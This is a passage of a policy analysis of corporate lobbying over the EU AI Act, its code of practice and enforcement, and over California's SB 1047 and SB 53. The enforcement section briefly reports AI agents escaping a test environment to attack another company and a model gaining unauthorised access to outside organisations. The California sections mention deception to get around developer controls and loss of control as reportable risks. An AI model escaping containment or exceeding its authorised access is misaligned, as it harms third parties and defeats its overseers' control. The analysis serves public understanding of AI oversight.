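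The version of the Act that Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 omitted both the amendment and earlier wording that treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that a new exemption for AI that merely assists human decisions also matched what OpenAI wanted. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views. The paper shows what OpenAI wanted, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI caused the changes. Google and Microsoft had been asking for much the same thing, and the conservative MEP Axel Voss publicly objected that Parliament's earlier plan would classify many harmless activities as high-risk.

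The companies had access to EU officials and legislators. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) counted 97 meetings on AI between senior Commission officials and outside groups in 2023, of which 84 were with companies or trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Members of the European Parliament recorded 277 meetings that year, two-thirds of them with industry. The busiest month was March, when Parliament's lead negotiators proposed putting systems like ChatGPT in the high-risk category. The parliamentary figures are incomplete because most members report their meetings voluntarily. Companies were not the only groups with access. In the parliamentary data that Schyns collected up to January 2023, Google had the most meetings, with 28, and the European consumer organisation BEUC came second, with 18.

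### France, Germany and Italy object

Parliament's version set separate duties for "foundation models", its term for large models trained on broad data. Developers would have to show that they had dealt with foreseeable risks, and disclose their use of copyrighted material. Parliament, the Council and the Commission held the final negotiation, known as the trilogue, in private. Google, Microsoft and Meta sent governments detailed rewrites, and Meta's ran to 134 pages.

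By October 2023 the negotiators were discussing tiers, with basic duties for all foundation models and stricter ones, including outside vetting, for the most capable. Microsoft asked governments to regulate only the most capable models in a paper dated four days before the press reported the idea. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes from the timing that Microsoft had inside information. Google wanted the negotiators to reject the top tier. Tiers were not only a corporate idea, since Open Future, which advocates for open-source developers, had proposed a similar scheme in July, as described in its *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate*.

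The most serious resistance then came from European governments. In November, France, Germany and Italy rejected binding rules for foundation models, whatever their size. Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* reports that they proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through a code of conduct, under which developers would publish data sheets on their models and the results of bias studies. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) adds that the proposal included no sanctions at first.

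Verfassungsblog (2023) and Taylor Wessing (2023) attribute the governments' change of position to pressure from domestic AI companies, which Verfassungsblog identifies as Aleph Alpha of Germany and Mistral of France. Mistral had about 18 employees and had raised €105 million within four weeks of its founding. One of its founding advisers, the former French digital minister Cédric O, wrote that Parliament's rules would in effect prohibit European language models. This fits Stigler's observation that small firms have more weight in politics than in the market. However, France's own industrial policy also favored a European competitor to ChatGPT, so Mistral may have been pressing a government that already agreed with it.

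According to an estimate that Corporate Europe Observatory cites, the top tier would have covered about ten providers, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. It would probably not have covered Mistral in 2023, so Mistral's objection makes more sense as a worry about the duties for smaller models, or about the top-tier duties it would face if it grew as it hoped.

Parliament's negotiators walked out of one meeting. The Commission then drafted a compromise that, according to Taylor Wessing, kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall. The three institutions reached a deal in December 2023 that set 10^25 operations as the threshold for the stricter duties.

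### What companies asked for and what they got

The requests below come from the documents that Schyns, Perrigo and Corporate Europe Observatory published, apart from the three governments' proposal.

| Request | Who made it | Result in the adopted Act |
|---|---|---|
| Do not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Granted |
| Include no section on general-purpose AI | Microsoft | Refused; they have their own chapter |
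| Exempt AI that only assists human decisions | OpenAI | Largely granted; companies judge for themselves whether they qualify |
| Regulate only the most capable models | Microsoft | Granted for safety duties, refused for copyright and most documentation |
| Remove the duty to disclose copyrighted training material | Google, Microsoft, Meta | Replaced by a public summary of all training content |
| Remove references to independent experts | Microsoft | Granted |
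| Exempt models that are not on the market | Microsoft | Largely granted, though its scope is now in dispute |
| Report energy efficiency instead of environmental impact | Microsoft | Close to granted; developers document energy use |
| Use codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first | France, Germany, Italy | Partly granted; a code helps to show compliance, and fines began a year after the duties |

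Whether this amounts to corrosive capture depends heavily on which earlier text the Act is compared with. It is weaker than Parliament's proposals of early 2023, as the companies wanted, but much stronger than the 2021 draft, which placed no obligations on model developers. The companies failed to keep a chapter on their models out of the Act, and they largely lost on copyright. At most, this is what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture.

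The removal of independent experts from the duty to test models is the best candidate for regulatory capture in these rules. Microsoft asked for the removal in writing, and the US government urged negotiators to accept experts who were not fully independent. The final duty does not mention outsiders. Developers have an obvious reason to prefer testing their own models, but the change may also have had a public-interest reason, since few people outside the large developers could test such models in 2023.

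### The duties now in force

*Article 53*, on the European Commission's website, requires every provider of a general-purpose model to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and to publish a summary of the content it used for training. Most providers must also keep technical documentation for the authorities, including test results, and give customers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. This last duty addresses the small companies' complaint that they must vouch for a model they cannot inspect.

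Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly those whose capabilities match the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations (European Commission, *Article 51*). A company can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities do not present such a risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, and it can change the threshold without a new law. In 2024, a handful of companies were developing such models (European Commission, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, 2024).

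Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reprints the additional duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. It must report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack.

| Duty | Open-weight model without systemic risk | Closed model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
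|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy and public training summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Documentation for authorities and customers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Safety evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the lighter treatment, an open-weight model needs a licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute it, and its developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use it. A licence that bars certain users may not qualify. BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* says the exception exists because open models can help research and make AI more transparent. The exception does not cover models with systemic risk, because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them.

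Small companies get less help. The Act's preamble calls for simpler ways for them to comply, but the rules for general-purpose models have no revenue threshold like the one in California's SB 53. A start-up is exempt from the safety duties only if its model lacks systemic risk. A small developer of a closed model still has to write the documentation, and it can be fined up to €15 million for breaking the rules.

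### How the code of practice works

The code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, sets out specific steps for meeting the duty to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", which the Act states only in general terms. Companies that sign the code can rely on it to show compliance until official technical standards exist, while those that do not sign must show the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

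The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter provides a standard form for the documentation. The copyright chapter commits signatories not to bypass paywalls or ignore website instructions that bar crawlers.

Under the safety chapter, a company first writes a safety framework that describes how it will identify risks, what level of risk it will accept and what it will do if a model exceeds that level. Before releasing a model, it tests the model and sends a report justifying the release to the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission. The company must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code also gives a company two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report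 a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days to report a death.

The safety chapter restores part of what Microsoft had asked legislators to remove. Signatories must use independent evaluators unless the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed, or they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The second exception suggests that the shortage of evaluators was a real problem, but it also gives companies that dislike outside testing an incentive to search less thoroughly.

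### Who influenced the code

Independent experts wrote the code. Nearly a thousand participants commented on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The Commission also invited model providers to separate workshops with the lead authors, reasoning that providers would have to follow the code. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl objected to this arrangement. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* quotes their conclusion that large technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages from early on in the process".

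The workshops are easy to defend on practical grounds, because a testing procedure protects nobody if no laboratory can carry it out. But civil society groups had no equivalent meetings to argue that a company was exaggerating how difficult a test would be. In the three-tier model Dal Bó describes, the company's private information gives it power in this situation.

The companies also had leverage because the code was voluntary, and a code without signatories would have embarrassed the Commission. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that in early 2025 Meta's top lobbyist refused to sign without significant changes, and that Google cast doubt on its participation. The third draft, in March, dropped most of the performance indicators that companies would have had to measure. It also moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks that developers must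 assess to those they might consider. Civil rights groups complained about that change in particular. The final code kept the four risks that developers must assess, but signatories also had to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights.

These changes followed the companies' threats, but some may have another explanation. The drafters could have moved discrimination simply because it usually depends on how a bank or an employer uses a model, and other parts of the Act and existing equality law already deal with it. Copyright holders were also unhappy with the final text, which a coalition of their organisations called a missed opportunity.

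In July 2025 the chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

### Signatures and refusals

Mistral still signed the code of practice, and Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) also lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. Google signed with reservations, warning that the Act and the code could slow European AI if they departed from existing copyright law, delayed approvals or exposed trade secrets.

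Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for model developers and went far beyond the Act. The provision for independent evaluators is an example of the second complaint, since the Act itself does not require them. Meta still has the same duties under the Act, but no agreed way to show that it has met them.

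Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the code's safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act's transparency and copyright requirements. xAI said it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the code would seriously harm innovation and that the copyright rules overreached.

Meta, one of the richest companies, rejected the whole code, while Mistral, one of the smallest at the frontier, accepted all of it. This does not fit the simple explanation that the largest companies wanted the code as a barrier to smaller rivals. Companies may also have signed without liking the code, because signing reduces the chance of an expensive dispute with the regulator, and those that already had a safety framework gave up relatively little.

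### What companies did differently

In 2023, researchers at Stanford compared existing models with Parliament's draft and found that providers rarely disclosed enough about their data, computing power or use. The Act has since led to new documents and more contact with regulators. The European Commission says that most providers of the most advanced models are implementing the code, and that the AI Office has held technical dialogues with them since 2025 to improve how they assess risk. These dialogues are confidential, so it is hard for outsiders to know what the companies changed as a result.

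Compliance with the easier duties has been patchy. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that more than 30 companies had published no training summaries a year after the duty to do so took effect. Nobody could fine them until August 2026, so their behavior was roughly consistent with the inequality C < pF + L + M when p is zero.

The effect on safety frameworks is harder to isolate. The code listed harmful manipulation as a risk that signatories must assess, and two months later, in September 2025, Google DeepMind added it to its Frontier Safety Framework. The timing suggests that the code had some influence, but the company attributed the change to its own research. Several developers had also published frameworks before the code was written, and the code drew on them.

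Most of the well-known cases of AI products being blocked, delayed or withheld in Europe have little to do with the AI Act. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard that summer after questions from the Irish data protection regulator. In 2024, at the same regulator's request, Meta paused plans to train models on Europeans' public posts. It then withheld a model that could process images, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. Apple also delayed its AI features in the EU that year, blaming the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes the largest platforms open up to rivals.

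The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. An earlier delay by a company cannot have been a way of complying with them, though it could have been preparation for them. In May 2023, Sam Altman threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he withdrew the threat within days.

Competition law still has more visible effects. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act in July 2026, and that Google stopped favouring its other services in its search results in September. Those changes came from a different law that has been enforced for longer, so they are not evidence that the AI Act works.

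### The Digital Omnibus

The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI before the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. The amendment delayed the requirements for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for software used in areas such as hiring and education, a delay of 16 months, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, a delay of 12 months.

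Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl blame lobbying. Their analysis, published in January 2026 and summarised in Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU*, argues that the Commission adopted the large technology companies' main messages. The two groups were objecting to a wider package that would also reopen the GDPR. According to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million in 2025 on influencing EU technology rules.

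The Commission had another reason for the delay. The technical standards for high-risk systems were late, and a manufacturer cannot easily design a product to meet a standard that does not exist. This would be a reason to postpone even if no company had asked for it, but it does not explain why the standards were late. One anonymous participant told Corporate Europe Observatory in 2023 that companies with money and staff dominated the standards committees. If companies slowed the work on purpose, the delay would be a much stronger case of capture, but evidence of that intent is missing.

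In July 2025, the chief executives asked for a two-year delay to the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Omnibus gave a shorter delay for high-risk systems and none for general-purpose models. It kept the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and the date on which fines could begin. It mainly helped companies that sell AI for particular uses, including many European manufacturers, and gave frontier developers little relief from the duties on their models.

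### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, test them itself, order companies to reduce risks, impose fines, and have models withdrawn or recalled. Companies have longer to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025, so a company's duties can differ from one model to the next.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. In one set, the AI Office asked leading developers about security, independent evaluation and how they monitor models in use. The other set went to the companies without training summaries, which also had to explain how they comply with copyright law. The requests were titled "Simple request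 for information", but a company can still be fined for an incomplete or misleading answer. A request does not mean that the Commission has found a breach.

The safety questions had become urgent in July, when OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. The Commission is also building its own secure facilities for testing models, which would make it less dependent on what developers choose to reveal.

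In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office had found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen listed the same subjects as the August requests on safety, so she may have been naming two recipients of those requests rather than announcing a new round. Both companies received requests even though they had signed the code.

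Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, much as Microsoft had asked in 2023. A Commission official told journalists that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The text gives that reading some support, because it requires providers to assess risks from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. The Commission also expects companies to give notice while a model is still in development. But the duty to assess risks falls on a model's provider, and a company could argue that it is not a provider until it offers the model to somebody. If the narrower reading wins, a developer could postpone most of its EU duties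 by keeping its most capable model for internal use, even if that model could break into other companies' computers.

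## California's SB 1047: how companies changed a bill before it was vetoed

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have required the developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophes. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill is unusually good evidence about how companies influence legislation, because they sent California's politicians letters explaining what they wanted, and anyone can compare those letters with the drafts. The EU's negotiators, by contrast, settled the final text of the AI Act in private.

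### The bill as introduced

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, on 7 February 2024. The original version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model likely to perform about as well on standard benchmarks. A start-up with an unusually efficient training method could therefore have fallen under the bill without spending very much.

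Before training such a model, a developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility of a hazardous capability. A hazardous capability was the ability to help someone cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, to do at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks or autonomous criminal conduct, or to cause comparable harm. A developer that could exclude such a capability had to certify this under penalty of perjury, and was then exempt from most of the other duties.

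The bill required any other developer to write a safety framework, called a safety and security protocol, that set out its tests and the conditions for shutting the model down. The developer also had to be able to shut the model down, protect it from theft, and follow guidance from a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. The bill required outside audits only "as appropriate". The attorney general could seek fines of up to 10 per cent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 per cent for later ones.

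Some provisions had little to do with catastrophes. For example, developers and large cloud companies had to publish uniform prices.

### The June amendments

The bill had no cost test when the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) considered it in April. By June it had dropped its benchmark test and covered only models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that 10^26 operations was about ten times the computing power used for any existing model.

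The same committee considered a complaint from the California Chamber of Commerce, a business group, that the bill made developers judge a model's safety before training it, when they could not yet test it. The committee agreed that this was confusing and removed the exemption for models that developers had certified as safe. This made the bill stricter, because every developer of a covered model would now have to assess it.

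The committee made two other important changes. From 2028, a developer would need a certificate from an accredited outside auditor before releasing a covered model. The duty to shut down a model would apply only to copies the developer controlled. This answered a fair objection from open-weight developers that they could not shut down a model on somebody else's computer.

### Who opposed the bill, and why

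OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August to oppose the bill. It argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because the risks concern national security, and that state agencies would compete with federal ones for scarce experts. It also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that engineers would leave California. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) quotes Wiener's reply that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". He is nearly right, because although OpenAI mentioned the safety protocols and the agencies that would enforce them, it mainly objected that they would be a state's responsibility.

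The argument about engineers leaving is weak. The bill's definition of a developer did not depend on where the company was based, so a company that moved its headquarters but kept selling its models in California would probably still have been covered. The case for federal law is stronger in principle, since weapons risks do not stop at state borders. However, OpenAI said the bills it supported in Congress would back the US AI Safety Institute, research resources and education, none of which would have replaced the duties in SB 1047.

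Google, Meta and Microsoft also sent lawmakers long letters but wrote little in them about the bill's protection for whistleblowers, according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024). The article also reports Google's claim that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment" and Meta's claim that it would deter innovation there. Meta had a particular reason to worry because it let other people download and modify its Llama models, and the bill would have made developers partly responsible for what happened after that.

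More than 130 start-up founders signed a letter with the incubator Y Combinator, warning that the bill's "vague language" could "kill California tech". The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* objected that certifying safety amounted to guaranteeing against misuse. CalChamber (2024), the Chamber's news service, reported opposition from academic researchers at seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California.

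### Who supported it

Three advocacy groups, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, sponsored the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported it. Elon Musk also supported it in a post on X, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). His support was consistent with his signing of a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He also owned xAI, which competed with OpenAI but would have faced the same duties if it trained a large enough model.

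Anthropic's position changed during the summer. In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) refused to support the bill as written, but promised to support it if legislators made all of its proposed amendments. It agreed that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. It mainly objected that the state would enforce detailed standards before anyone knew the best methods. Anthropic had spent months writing its own safety framework and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the framework to a product.

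After the legislature amended the bill in August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the new version was "halfway" between the original and its own proposal, and that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs. It added that it was not certain of this, and it did not ask him to sign the bill.

### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

The right-hand columns describe the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) as both houses passed it at the end of August.

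| Anthropic's request in July | Text in August | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Division gone; the Government Operations Agency and a nine-member board take some of its powers | Partly granted |
| Before any harm, enforce only the duty to have, follow and be honest about a protocol, except where a catastrophe is imminent | Fines on developers for safety breaches only after harm or for an imminent threat; court orders possible for any breach | Largely granted |
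| Make the quality of the protocol a factor in judging "reasonable care" | One of four factors | Granted |
| Let companies decide what the protocol contains | Companies choose their tests, but the law lists what the protocol must cover | Partly granted |
| Remove uniform pricing and references to perjury | Both gone | Granted |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10 per cent of the original cost, whichever is greater | $10 million, plus a compute threshold | Largely granted |
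| Remove identity checks on large cloud customers | Kept | Refused |
| Narrow the protection for whistleblowers and exclude contractors | Still broad, and contractors included | Refused |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | 72 hours | Refused |

Wiener said the August amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). This is more direct evidence of a company's influence than anything in the European case, where timing was usually the only evidence linking a request to a change.

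### How the amendments changed the incentive to prevent harm

The limit on fines probably mattered most. Suppose a company trains a model with $200 million of computing power and can save $5 million by skipping some safety tests. If the attorney general can fine it $20 million for skipping them and has a 40 per cent chance of finding out, the expected fine is $8 million, so the company runs the tests.

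Now suppose the company pays only after a disaster. Skipping the tests adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that would cause $50 billion of damage, so the public's expected loss is $50 million. But a company worth $2 billion can pay no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $2 million, and it skips the tests. A company worth $100 billion could pay the whole $50 billion and would run them. (All of these figures are invented.) Liability after a disaster therefore deters the richest developers better than it deters smaller laboratories with equally dangerous models, and it deters every developer poorly if the catastrophe is large enough.

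Anthropic replied that officials might require the wrong tests, and that fining a developer for skipping $5 million tests would be a waste if those tests would not have prevented anything. The final bill also kept other ways to act before a disaster. In February, Wiener's text had allowed court orders only after harm or an imminent threat, but had not limited fines in this way. The August text reversed this, so the attorney general could no longer fine a developer for an inadequate protocol that had hurt nobody, but could ask a judge to order a better one. Anthropic was still uneasy about that power.

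The bill's standard of care fell in stages. The February version required a developer to "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability, the June version required its protocol to give "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk, and the August version required it to take "reasonable care". Courts already use reasonable care to decide ordinary negligence cases. A developer that took sensible precautions would not have broken the law just because a disaster still happened. Judges would have considered how good the protocol was, how faithfully the company followed it, how well it had investigated the risks, and how its protocol compared with those of similar developers. That comparison would have pushed laggards to catch up, but it would have done less to raise standards across the industry, because if every developer wrote a weak protocol, each would look reasonable beside the others.

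Without the Frontier Model Division, developers would have had more freedom to choose their own tests. They could have dropped a bad test quickly, but they could also have more easily chosen tests that their models were likely to pass. The new board would have approved the state's rules for auditors and its changes to the compute thresholds. One of its nine seats was reserved for someone from the AI industry, though no member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

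The amendments removed the requirement for an auditor's certificate before release, but they also made audits annual and moved their start from 2028 to 2026, which appears to be a loss for the companies. Developers would have had to publish the auditor's report, with some redactions, and show the attorney general the full version on request. As Anthropic pointed out, they would not have had to adopt the auditor's recommendations.

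### Newsom's veto

Newsom rejected OpenAI's argument that this was a job for the federal government. He wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, and that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

Newsom first objected to the size threshold. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so a law covering only the largest could give the public a false sense of security. This is a good argument against relying on compute alone, but it would usually support a broader bill, and the veto left models of every size unregulated. The bill let the state update the compute threshold every year from 2027 but did not let officials lower the $100 million cost test, so a cheap but dangerous model would have stayed outside the law until the legislature acted.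 Wiener's February text, with its benchmark test, would have been less open to this criticism, so Newsom was objecting partly to a change that protected small companies.

Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting and applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large model. The setting is a sensible test for software that ranks job applicants but a poor one for a general chatbot, because someone seeking help with a biological weapon can use the same product that other people use for recipes. The blogger TheZvi objects in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that a developer who restricts only the permitted uses of a dangerous model cannot make users comply. Developers would have had to assess the whole model for the risk of mass casualties and damage on the scale of $500 million, rather than meet standards for each function.

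Newsom's demand for empirical evidence is harder to dismiss. Nobody had shown that danger begins at 10^26 operations, and the Assembly committee thought GPT-4 was unlikely to be able to cause a critical harm. But a bill about models that do not yet exist cannot be based on tests of those models, so legislators who want to act before a catastrophe have to rely on forecasts. Newsom did not say how much evidence would be enough. West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reports that he commissioned a group of academics, including the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, to study the risks. California passed a narrower law, SB 53, the following year. Anthropic endorsed it and contrasted its disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

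### Capture or sound objections

A company that hoped to use regulation against smaller rivals had little reason to want SB 1047, because the bill placed nearly all of its costs on the largest developers. Most of those developers opposed it, which fits corrosive capture much better than an attempt to keep rivals out. Anthropic is a possible exception, since it already had a safety framework and would have gained if competitors had to write one. But it had said that OpenAI and Google had similar frameworks, so the advantage would have been small. Anthropic also asked for fewer detailed rules and more reliance on liability in court, whereas Yandle expected companies to prefer statutes to common law.

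Some of the opponents' complaints were right. Developers could not test a model before it existed, and uniform pricing had no obvious connection with bioweapons. Removing those provisions helped companies and improved the bill. The limit on fines is the amendment that looks most like capture, because Anthropic asked for it in writing and it reduced the pressure on developers to act before anyone was hurt. But Anthropic gave a reason for it that makes sense regardless of the company's profits. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this is clear influence and at most weak capture.

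The trade groups' behaviour after the August amendments deserves more suspicion. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) told legislators that "no amount of fine-tuning" could repair the bill. In its request for a veto, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) still complained of "unrealistic guarantees" and of liability "regardless of culpability", although the bill by then asked mainly for reasonable care. A group that keeps the same objections after a legislature has largely met them probably dislikes the duties themselves. The Chamber also argued that one national law would be better, and it may sincerely believe that.

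The veto gave these opponents what they wanted, but members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi, had also urged Newsom to reject the bill. After the August amendments, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still found "substantial problems". Newsom's reasons differed from OpenAI's, although he opened his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The letters cannot show how much the companies' opposition influenced him.

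Start-ups worried instead that the law would apply to them when they modified another company's large model. Wiener answered that fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) would count only if it cost more than $10 million. That protected almost every start-up from direct duties, but they could still be affected if the companies whose models they used became more cautious. If Meta might be liable for what others did with Llama, it could publish fewer models or attach stricter conditions to them.

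Assigning that responsibility is difficult whoever writes the law. The Assembly committee compared OpenAI's advice on fine-tuning with leaked and possibly unreliable figures for GPT-4's training. The comparison suggests that fine-tuning can begin to change a model's behaviour with about one 65-millionth as much text as the original training used. A start-up, or a terrorist, could therefore undo a developer's safeguards for far less than $10 million. The August text dealt with this badly because its definition of a modified model, read literally, excluded copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million. A court might still have found that the original model "materially enabled" the harm. The exclusion reduced the risk for Meta and for the start-ups that relied on it, but it also weakened the incentive to build safeguards that are hard to remove.

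## California's SB 53: what happened when voluntary safety frameworks became law

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and leaves nearly all the technical decisions to developers. A large company must write its own safety framework, publish it and follow it. Several companies had already published such frameworks voluntarily, so the law tests what happens when a company's voluntary commitments become enforceable.

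### What the law requires

The law applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million. The table is based on the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written just before the final votes.

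| Duty | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Publish a summary of each new model's risk assessments | No | Yes |
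| Send the state regular summaries of the risks of using models internally | No | Yes |

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it uses outside testers and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The law sets no minimum standard for these practices, so a company that rarely used outside testers could apparently comply by stating that in its framework.

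The company has to review its framework every year and may change it at any time. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. Under that wording, a company could drop a promise, release a model the next day and publish its reasons four weeks later.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. There are four kinds of incident:

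- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Only the last can happen before anyone is hurt.

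The law also forbids retaliation against employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, California already protected all employees who reported a violation of any law. The new rule therefore matters most when an employee reports a serious danger that doesn't involve breaking a law.

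The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law firm O'Melveny says these penalties apply to large frontier developers. On that reading, smaller frontier developers have duties under the law but do not face these fines.

### What opponents got removed

The committee's analysis lists changes that legislators had already made "to address opposition concerns". The most important are below.

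| Subject | Earlier version | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Revenue threshold for the heaviest duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Updating the definition of a covered developer | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, on a state department's advice |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected by this law |
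| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |

Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators amended it further, although the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to react to the latest text. Anthropic was the only frontier developer the committee named as a supporter.

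The committee's summary of positions mentions neither OpenAI nor Meta. A company can avoid a public fight by leaving the opposition to a trade group. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that the industry was complaining to Wiener's office, mostly in private, about paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws.

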